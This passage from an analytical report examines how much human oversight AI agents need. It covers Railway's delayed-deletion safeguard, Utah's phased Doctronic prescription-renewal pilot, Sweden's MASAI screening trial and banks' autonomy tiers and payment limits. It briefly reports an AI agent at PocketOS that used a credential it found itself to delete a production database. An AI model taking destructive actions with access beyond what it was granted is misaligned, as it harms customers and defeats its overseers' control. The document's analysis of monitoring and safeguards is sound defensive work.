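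Before the PocketOS accident, Abdelwahab had described how the delay works in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. Railway marks the volume for deletion, schedules the erasure and emails the account's administrators. If someone cancels within 48 hours, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise it permanently erases the data. After the accident, Railway applied the same delay to deletions made through the API and to the associated backups.

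Crane had asked for a stronger barrier, a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway chose a delay partly because customers' automated scripts send commands to the API and expect Railway to carry them out, often with nobody present to answer a message. A delay lets the scripts keep running and still gives people time to reverse a mistake. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives speed as another reason, because an agent goes straight on to its next step when a person may hesitate before a bad command.

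Other hosts have made similar changes. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) announces that customers can reverse deletions made on the dashboard or through software. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a customer's nightly backups along with the database. It now keeps them for one day by default and up to 60 days on request.

Railway kept human review. Its own AI agent, available to customers from the dashboard, prepares destructive changes and waits for the user to review them. The delay protects customers when a command arrives by another route, as it did at PocketOS.

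### Narrower access rights

PocketOS would hardly have needed either remedy if the token had only been able to change web domains. The agent could still have sent the deletion command, but Railway would have refused it. Narrow access rights work without anyone's attention and don't slow down permitted actions. However, they take effort to set up, and rights that are too narrow block legitimate work until somebody changes them.

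Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or a single environment within it, but concedes that customers could easily create a token with more access than they needed. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but it could not have managed the live service's domains. For that, PocketOS needed a token limited to certain operations, which Crane asked Railway to provide.

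Some people on social media criticised PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane answered that the agent had found the token on its own, according to Information Age. That is true, but an agent that can read a file can use any credential in it, so an organisation has to count every credential within an agent's reach as part of the agent's access. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and leaves none on the user's computer.

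### What each remedy costs

| | Adding a reviewer | Delaying permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a correct change takes effect | Until the reviewer is free | None, though the data remains in storage for 48 hours |
| Regular cost | Staff time for every change | Extra storage |
| Attention needed | Before every change | After a mistake, within 48 hours |
| Mistakes covered | Any that the reviewer recognises | Deletions only |

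If a team makes 200 changes a week to its live systems and two colleagues each spend 15 minutes reviewing every change, as they might under a rule like Amazon's, review takes 100 hours a week. A deletion delay uses some extra storage. After a mistake, the team still has to spend time restoring the data, and customers may lose service until it does. The delay can also be a problem when the team wants to delete data immediately, for instance after storing a customer's medical records by accident.

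In those 100 hours, however, reviewers can also notice problems that don't involve deletion, such as a wrong price, a security hole or a badly timed release. A team that switched entirely from review to delayed deletion would save most of those hours but lose these other checks.

The two remedies also require different amounts of attention. A reviewer has to find the one bad change among many good ones before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer has argued that this kind of oversight breaks down because people are inconsistent. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports that view. Amazon's reviewers may do better, since a colleague checking a documented change makes fewer and larger decisions than a programmer clicking through prompts.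 A delay requires less attention because people can notice the damage without watching for it, as Crane did when his database was deleted.

### When an organisation can review less

A delay can justify less review only if people will notice the mistake and undo it before the time runs out. PocketOS noticed within minutes, and Railway estimates that restoring an ordinary backup takes a few seconds to a few minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. That may not be enough for an archive that staff open once a month. If an agent deletes it at nine on a Friday evening, Railway will erase it at nine on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work. The email to administrators helps only if one of them reads it over the weekend.

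The agent must also be unable to remove the protection. ScyllaDB lets customers turn off backup retention through its API, so an agent with broad enough rights could delete a database and its backups together. Delayed deletion therefore works best with narrow access rights. With both in place, a company could reasonably let an agent delete volumes without approval and have a person check pending deletions each day.

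A company should also consider the harm that occurs before anyone undoes the mistake. Restoring the database did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in its six-hour outage, or about 17,500 a minute if the losses were even. At that rate, reversing the faulty change within ten minutes would have limited the loss to about 175,000 orders. If that is still more than a company is prepared to lose, the change needs a careful check before release.

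Restoring a company's records can correct its files, but it can't undo some of an agent's actions. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong supplier, the company can ask the supplier to delete it, but someone may already have read it. If an agent pays a fraudster, the money may be gone before the bank can recall it.

Emails and payments still need a reviewer even when they are held before going out. People soon complain about a missing database, but a wrong payment in a queue looks like all the others until somebody examines it. A person should therefore approve any payment or disclosure that the agent's access rights allow but that would cause a larger loss than the company is willing to accept.

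## Medicine: prescription renewals in Utah and breast screening in Sweden

A wrong prescription, like a wrong payment, is harder to reverse than the deletion of a recoverable database, because a patient cannot return a dose she has swallowed. American law generally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Since January 2026, however, Utah has let Doctronic, an AI agent from a company of the same name, renew existing prescriptions under a plan that reduces doctors' review in three phases. In Sweden, researchers tested using an AI system's risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two would read a breast scan.

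### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The agent matches the photograph to her name and searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the agent sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

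The agent escalates a case to a doctor when it finds conflicting information, a complicated history or signs of a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the prescription came from an AI system.

The agent may renew about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

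The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring does not keep all such drugs off the list. Nonalgorithmic points out that two drugs on the list, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, require blood tests for safe use. In the same memo, the Office proposed that patients have current laboratory values on file before renewing certain blood thinners, which were also on the list.

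### Three phases of review

Utah's plan is graduated autonomy written into a contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | What a doctor can do about an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out | Stop the prescription |
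| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Contact the patient, who may have started taking the medicine |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month, afterwards | Contact the patient, if her renewal is in the sample |

In phase one a human is in the loop, and in phase three a human is over the loop. Phase two falls between the two, because a doctor still reviews every decision but can no longer prevent the first doses.

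Published accounts disagree about what the figure of 250 refers to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class in advance, and Nonalgorithmic also gives 250 per class. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes, so on that reading doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

The agreement itself refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drugs they take. Its title includes the word "draft", but state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as a number of patients. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state could have changed the number since, but neither its April letter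 to the medical board nor its May memo mentions a change.

With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors would see fewer than one and a half patients per drug on average. Many of those patients would be renewing common drugs such as atorvastatin, for cholesterol, so phase one could end before doctors had checked a single renewal of some rarer and riskier drugs.

The agreement also does not specify what Doctronic must achieve to leave a phase. In phase one, the company measures how many requests the agent approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but none of these measures has a pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since told new applicants, in *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, to propose benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a procedure for moving back if results worsen or patients are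 harmed.

### The current phase

Doctors were still approving every renewal in August, seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic reported that the state was only then reviewing the company's figures, and it mentioned no move to phase two, so the pilot is probably still in phase one.

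On its page about the *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, which it updated in July, Doctronic tells patients that a doctor need not approve each renewal. That is true of the program's later phases, but that month the state's rules still required a doctor's approval. Patients therefore can't rely on the company's description to know whether anyone will check a request before it goes out.

The length of phase one suggests that 250 patients is a minimum and that reaching it does not automatically start phase two. The original agreement ran for 12 months from signing, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 more months. The service was still running in November, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

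In phase two, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for those 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10 per cent of cases. With a 10 per cent sample, doctors would check the renewals of about 100 patients, and phase two would be hardly stricter than phase three.

### How often doctors agreed with the agent

In May the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Doctors working for Doctronic reviewed its decisions.

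When the agent recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91 per cent of the time, according to the company. In the remaining cases, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. The company's 97 per cent figure includes every case in which either doctor found the renewal appropriate, so neither doctor accepted about three in 100 recommended renewals.

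This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because a second doctor looked only at the cases in which the first had doubts. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91 approvals, they would probably have questioned a few. Doctors disagree with each other about renewals, and Doctronic's data sheet attributes part of the gap to this. To measure that disagreement fairly, the company would need two doctors to judge every case, or at least a random sample, without seeing each other's answers. The 91 per cent is the better guide to how often one doctor would accept the agent's decision.

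Both figures also depend on the information the agent gathered. The doctors judged each renewal on that information, which would not normally include the patient's full medical record. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem, the agent and both doctors could agree on a renewal that her own doctor would have refused. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a JAMA Internal Medicine article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

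In May the Office considered requiring access to patients' records but decided to recommend a weaker rule. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their record or take a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined both. The Office argued that about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular primary care doctor, and that many conventional renewals also go through without a full record. For example, pharmacists may dispense emergency refills from their own files. But the Office conceded that these comparisons are limited, because a patient's history matters most in treating long-term conditions, as Doctronic does.

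The agent also made errors in the other direction. Doctors agreed with it in 69 per cent of clinical escalations and considered it overly cautious in 31 per cent. An unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time and delays the medicine. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save work, but the earlier results would become a weaker guide because doctors would have checked a more cautious version of the agent than the one renewing prescriptions.

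### The figures for January to September

Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the agent completed fewer than 600 of them. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah public radio station KUER published these figures on 22 October from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained.

These numbers look hard to reconcile with the earlier results. At 72 per cent of all 2,317 requests, the agent would have recommended about 1,670 renewals. The two sets of figures cover different periods, but a likelier explanation is that they count different things. Many requests may have ended before the agent made a medical decision, because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. Either way, the agent finished at most about a quarter of the requests, so the pilot has so far saved much less work than one would expect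 from the 72 per cent figure.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the agent and somebody flagged a safety concern. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals in all, that is just over 2 per cent, close to the 3 per cent that neither doctor had accepted in the first five months. These were disagreements, not injuries. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disputed cases so far ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic rated the cases using a published scale.

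The company reports no adverse events. This is reassuring about the service as it runs today, but it is weaker evidence about the agent, because in phase one a doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives it. The figures above show that doctors had to stop at least one renewal, and the number they stopped is a more useful measure for phases two and three.

Until recently, nobody outside the company had checked these results. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, an article on a commentary by Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one with ten volunteer clinicians.

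### What a clean record proves

Doctors might check 250 cases and find no serious errors even though the agent sometimes makes them. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1.2 per cent, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 1.2 per cent.

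A shortcut known as the rule of three gives almost the same answer. For a record without errors, the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases. The table applies it to a service that renews 20,000 prescriptions:

| Cases checked without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would mean in 20,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 48 |
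| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The scale is realistic if the service grows as its founders hoped when they told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use it in the first year. Each limit is the highest error rate consistent with the record, so the true number of errors could be far lower. But a regulator who lets the agent work alone after 250 clean cases has to be willing to accept 240 serious errors, because the record does not rule them out.

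The calculation also assumes that the doctors caught every serious error. If they caught only half, the limits would double, to 480 errors after phase one and 96 after phase two. Nobody has published a catch rate for Doctronic's reviewers. They have medical training and a single decision to make, so they may do far better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Doctronic could measure the rate by adding known bad renewals to the queue, as long as none could reach a pharmacy.

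Future cases must also resemble the ones that doctors checked. This assumption fails if the company changes the agent, adds riskier drugs or attracts sicker patients. Doctronic's founders have talked of making one such change, adding some injectable drugs to the list. After a substantial change, the count of clean cases should start again, at least for the part of the service that the change affects.

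A smaller problem with the count is that renewals for the same patient are not fully independent evidence. According to the company, many patients return quickly to renew a second or third medicine, and each renewal adds to the total. If a patient renews three medicines and the agent has misunderstood her kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong. If she is healthy, all three may be easy.

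This method is impractical for a very strict tolerance. To show that serious errors occur in no more than one renewal in 10,000, doctors would need to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. The agent completed fewer than 600 in nine months, so at that pace the check would take more than 37 years. The state would have to rely partly on other evidence, such as tests on old cases with known outcomes, and on keeping the most dangerous drugs off the list.

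The monthly samples in phase three can reveal that the agent has become worse, but they protect few individual patients. Out of 20,000 renewals, doctors would review between 1,000 and 2,000. If 48 renewals contained serious errors, about two to five of them would fall into the sample. The rest would be caught only if a pharmacist, the patient's own doctor or the patient noticed them. If the agent's error rate rose to 1.2 per cent, the sample would contain 12 to 24 errors, enough for doctors to notice that something had gone wrong.

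### Who decides how many errors are acceptable

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. Without that assessment, patients can spend months or years on unsuitable treatment. The board also objected that it learned of the agreement only after the service went live.

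The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

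This is a good answer for phase one. A renewal that a doctor has to approve is not obviously more dangerous than one at a busy clinic, where a doctor who has never met the patient may approve it with little review. But the board was also worried about what happens when a doctor no longer has to approve renewals, and the state offered little on that beyond a promise that the company would have to show consistent safety first. That later phase matters because the plan is supposed to save doctors' time, and it can't save much while they check every renewal.

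The dispute led the state to propose tighter limits. In its May memo, after consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, recent neurological decline and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these drugs would also see a doctor after about 90 days. By August the Office and the board had formed a joint working group.

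Several parties with different interests could claim the right to set the risk tolerance. Doctronic gains from every additional renewal and from reaching phase three quickly. The state wants cheaper and easier access to care. The doctors on the board know what a wrong renewal can do, but their profession also benefits from keeping prescribing to itself. Patients can be physically harmed by a wrong renewal, or by going without medicine when they can't get an appointment. In its memo, the Office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. This supports the case for easier access, but only some of those deaths involve renewals, so we can't tell from the estimate how many lives Doctronic could save.

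The company should have the least say, particularly if it can limit what it pays for its errors. Doctronic's terms of service capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and denied any liability for malpractice. In May the Office proposed that the company drop the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals under the pilot. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported a cap on damages and a requirement that patients take disputes to individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms could make those remedies hard to use.

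Utah's legislature gave the decision to the Office, which is accountable to the public in a way that Doctronic is not. But the Office has never published a limit on the agent's errors. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the program. They may be able to judge whether the agent meets a limit, but setting one requires medical judgment about how bad the errors would be and some understanding of what patients would accept.

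A single error limit for the whole list of drugs would make little sense. If the agent wrongly renewed cetirizine, an allergy drug, 48 times, most of those patients would come to no harm, but 48 wrong renewals of apixaban could lead to several serious bleeds. Before phase two begins, the state could consult the board and patients, set a separate limit for each group of drugs, and publish the limits with the error rate for ordinary renewals by doctors. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether 48 errors in 20,000 renewals would be better or worse than current practice.

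### The October expansion

In October, Utah extended its experiment to new kinds of care while phase one of the Doctronic pilot was apparently still running. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, lists prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

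The acne pilot goes further than renewals by letting the AI system issue a patient's first prescription. Doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). That is a sensible starting level, because a first prescription lacks two safeguards that a renewal has: a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and the patient has already tolerated the drug.

Legion's agent renews psychiatric medicines, and its plan also starts with closer review, for the first 250 requests. Legion's plan counts requests, while Doctronic's agreement counts patients, so the same number provides less evidence if some patients make more than one request. The Utah Department of Commerce bars the agent from renewing antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The agent must also refer the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs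 of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules apply however good the agent's record becomes. But the referral rule depends on the agent detecting the problem, and a patient who wants her medicine quickly may have a reason to hide it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Utah reduces human review as the number of past patients grows. The Swedish trial, MASAI, varied the amount of review from scan to scan. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Radiologists are scarce, and because most of the women have no cancer, the second reading usually confirms that there is nothing to find.

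The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the system had marked.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Hernström and colleagues had already reported the detection and workload figures in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

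| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI-supported group, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, while the share of healthy women they called back was almost the same. The most important check on whether the single readings were safe is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. These include the tumours that screening missed. The AI-supported group had 12 per cent fewer of them per woman.

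That difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Before they saw the results, the researchers had set a numerical tolerance of less than a 20 per cent increase, so the trial met its target. Utah has no equivalent tolerance for its prescription renewals.

The percentages, 73.8 and 80.5, are the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, 262 out of 355 with standard reading and 338 out of 420 with AI support. Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening. Some may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she did not need. Later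 screening rounds should help to show how many were of each kind.

The AI system in MASAI advises radiologists, and at least one radiologist reads every scan. The system does not call a woman back or send her home. The only decision it makes alone is that a scan gets no second reader. The trial is therefore good evidence for moving doctors' attention towards risky cases, but it did not test letting an AI system clear patients alone. It also does not settle whether radiologists who read fewer scans will lose some of their skill.

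Utah could still borrow the method. A doctor could keep approving renewals of blood thinners and heart drugs in advance, while renewals of allergy tablets were checked afterward, instead of all 190 drugs moving through the phases together. The state could also copy the control group by randomly assigning suitable requests either to the agent, with checks afterward, or to a doctor in the usual way. It could then follow both groups of patients for hospital visits and lapses in treatment, and compare the agent's errors with the doctors'. Such a trial would need many more patients than the pilot has attracted so far.

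## Banks and other firms: turning risk tolerance into limits on agents

Utah let an AI agent renew prescriptions without publishing how many errors the state would accept. Banks have more practice at setting such limits. A bank's board decides how much the bank is prepared to lose on bad loans or failed trades, and managers turn that decision into limits on the loans a branch can approve and the positions a trader can hold. A bank can set limits for an AI agent in the same way and enforce them through its payment software.

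### From the board's statement to the payment software

Some payments get stuck because a detail is wrong, such as a mistyped account number. Banks call these payment exceptions, and staff usually repair them. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that gives this work to an agent. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.

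In the example, the bank's risk appetite has two parts: the agent must never move money by itself, and a person must approve any message to a customer. The bank lets the agent read records, analyse the problem, draft text and write internal notes, but only staff can make payments or contact customers. If the agent tries to move money, the bank's software blocks the attempt and logs it. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the bank has to retest the agent before relying on the earlier assessment.

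A ban is easy to put into software, but a bank that accepts some risk has to set numerical limits. Suppose a second bank wants its agent to release small repaired payments without approval. Its board accepts minor losses in return for faster payments, as long as no customer suffers lasting harm. That statement is too vague to program into a payment system, so the bank's risk committee sets a tolerance for this activity. The bank may lose at most £20,000 a month on payments the agent sends to the wrong account, and it must refund affected customers the same day.

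The payments manager has to plan for a bad day, when the agent repeats one mistake on every payment, as well as an average one. The most the bank could lose before somebody notices is:

largest payment × number of payments before the next check × share of the money the bank cannot recover

If staff check the payments once a day, the agent can send up to £500 at a time, and the bank expects to recover half of any misdirected money, then 80 payments a day put £20,000 at risk (£500 × 80 × 0.5). If the bank expects to recover nothing, perhaps because fraudsters empty the accounts, the limit falls to 40 payments. If it expects to recover half and staff check twice a day, the agent could make 80 payments before each check. A single bad day could use up the month's tolerance, and the agent would then have to stop making payments until the committee had reviewed the loss.

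Ordinary mistakes would cost much less. If the agent makes 80 payments a day, averaging £200 each, and sends one in 500 to the wrong account, it would make three or four wrong payments over 21 working days, causing about £340 in lasting losses. The limit on the number of payments mainly protects against a mistake that the agent repeats.

| Limit in the payment software | What it guards against |
|---|---|
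| £500 per payment | A single large loss |
| 80 unapproved payments between daily checks | A repeated mistake |
| Only accounts the customer has paid before | Payments to a fraudster's new account |
| £500 a day to any one account | Splitting a large payment into small ones |
| Escalation if a payment exceeds a limit or the account name doesn't match | Guesses in doubtful cases |

Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, argued in November that banks have no reason to give an agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). That is a sensible starting point, but copying an employee's limits may not be enough. A clerk who can release payments of up to £500 might repair 60 in a day. An agent with the same authority could release thousands, so it also needs a limit on how many it can release.

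### The autonomy tiers

Hsu and colleagues propose that banks write a standard profile of each agent, stating how independently it works, the setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and the controls on it. They sort agents' independence into five tiers, based on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What a payments agent would do | Who or what takes over | What the bank must show |
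|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Suggest a repair, which an employee carries out | Nobody needs to | The agent cannot take actions |
| T1 | Carry out single steps, each at an employee's request | The employee | The agent cannot chain steps together |
| T2 | Carry out a repair in several steps, with an employee approving every material action | The employee, at any point | Employees make a real judgment when they approve |
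| T3 | Handle the whole repair, asking for help when it is uncertain or a set trigger applies | The employee, when asked | The agent asks at the right time and the employee can take over |
| T4 | Handle the whole repair without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a safe state | The system can stop, contain the damage and recover |

The second bank's agent belongs in T3 because it pays within its limits and hands the other cases to staff. To support that classification, the bank would need to measure how quickly an employee responds, how long she needs to take proper control, and what the agent does while it waits. The evidence for T2 comes from approval records, including how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The screen must also show reviewers exactly what the action will affect, such as the account receiving the money.

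Card-fraud software is an example of T4. It approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part, but only within preset rules. For such a system, the bank has to test what happens when something fails, including whether it can reverse changes and preserve important data.

If a bank hasn't specified an agent's limits or what happens when it fails, Hsu and colleagues give the agent no tier and call it "unprofiled". The bank must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

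A higher tier is not always more dangerous. A T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. Risk also depends on the type of action. Reading records without supervision is a less risky action than drafting a wire transfer for one-click approval, because a bank can't reverse the transfer. But an agent that reads records can be considerably riskier if the records are sensitive.

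The proposal also distinguishes between what a bank asserts about an agent, what the bank has tested, and what an independent assessor has tested. An agent's overall rating is its lowest rating on any of the four parts of its profile, so strong evidence about its permissions can't make up for weak evidence about human approval. In the two sample profiles, the claims expire after a month or after any material change, whichever comes first.

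The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and banks have yet to show that it works. One open question is how consistently different reviewers would assign the same agent to a tier.

### When approval is only a formality

Suppose the first bank now lets its agent send messages to customers after an employee approves them. Its policy puts the agent in T2. The employee approves 300 messages a day, spends about three seconds on each and never changes a word. Hsu and colleagues would put this agent in T3, regardless of the bank's policy.

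T2 relies on a person judging each action. If the employee accepts whatever appears on her screen, the agent in effect decides which messages go out, and she becomes a T3 backup who steps in only if something alerts her.

The bank can't solve the problem by changing the label to T3, because an agent in that tier needs escalation triggers and a handover that staff have practised. A bank that expected an employee to read every message may have built neither. Hsu and colleagues would treat a claim without evidence as unprofiled. The bank could restore careful review, build and test a handover, or restrict the messages so tightly that they no longer need approval. If its board allows no more than T2 for customer messages, the bank is also operating outside its risk appetite, even though nobody has changed a setting.

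As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a long run of approvals doesn't prove that the reviewer is inattentive. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless errors in the queue as a test, but they don't say what catch rate would separate real review from a formality. Until somebody tests possible thresholds, borderline cases will remain a matter of judgment, and the bank has an interest in judging them generously.

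### What financial supervisors expect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert, cover AI agents. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite and clear responsibilities. A firm also remains accountable for AI that a supplier provides, according to *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026).

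MAS lets firms decide how to meet these expectations, based on the nature and scale of their AI use. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and firms have until October 2028 to meet the parts on life-cycle controls for AI systems. According to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), the 2025 draft listed human oversight among the life-cycle controls, so the 2028 deadline may apply to human oversight. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

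In July, MAS and industry partners published a more detailed proposal, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Under SAFR, before an agent acts, software checks its identity, its authority, the firm's controls and the relevant risk thresholds. The software also keeps a record that is hard to alter. Firms have applied the framework to payments agents that carry out routine transactions within preset mandates, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. A bank could use SAFR to enforce a £500 limit, but the bank would still have to decide on that amount.

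These controls work best on a bank's own agents. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, reports that in November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts because the safeguards are still too weak. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell it from the customer. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to check an agent's identity and authority.

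American bank regulators have given less direction. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, which covers how banks test and control the models they rely on. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices instead. Hsu and colleagues say this gives banks more flexibility but leaves a gap in what supervisors expect. They have a reason to stress the gap because they are proposing a way to fill it, but the guidance does not set a level of human review for agents.

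FINRA oversees American brokerage firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what AI agents do and how to restrict their actions. FINRA's general rule that firms must supervise their business, however, is binding whether or not they use AI.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those rules require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and make named senior managers responsible for parts of the business. A British bank could therefore check only a sample of its AI agent's decisions on complaints, but a senior manager might have to defend that choice if the agent wrongly rejected hundreds of complaints.

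Letting firms set the level is practical because a supervisor can't know the right payment limit for every bank. But customers bear some of the harm, and a bank may weigh that harm less heavily than its own losses. Supervisors also struggle to compare banks that describe their agents in different terms. A standard profile would make comparison easier, even if each bank kept its own limits.

### How far tolerance differs and moves

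Within weeks, companies can change how much freedom they give agents. In VentureBeat's July 2026 survey, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 56 per cent in August. The question combines current practice with plans, so some of the fall may come from companies that dropped a plan without restricting any agent. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of companies.

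An October survey by the consulting firm KPMG reportedly found a larger shift, with the share of technology firms barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses rising from 22 to 67 per cent in one quarter. The technology edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the previous quarter draws on 100 senior leaders at American companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. It gives no figure for such bans, so it doesn't confirm the 22 per cent starting point.

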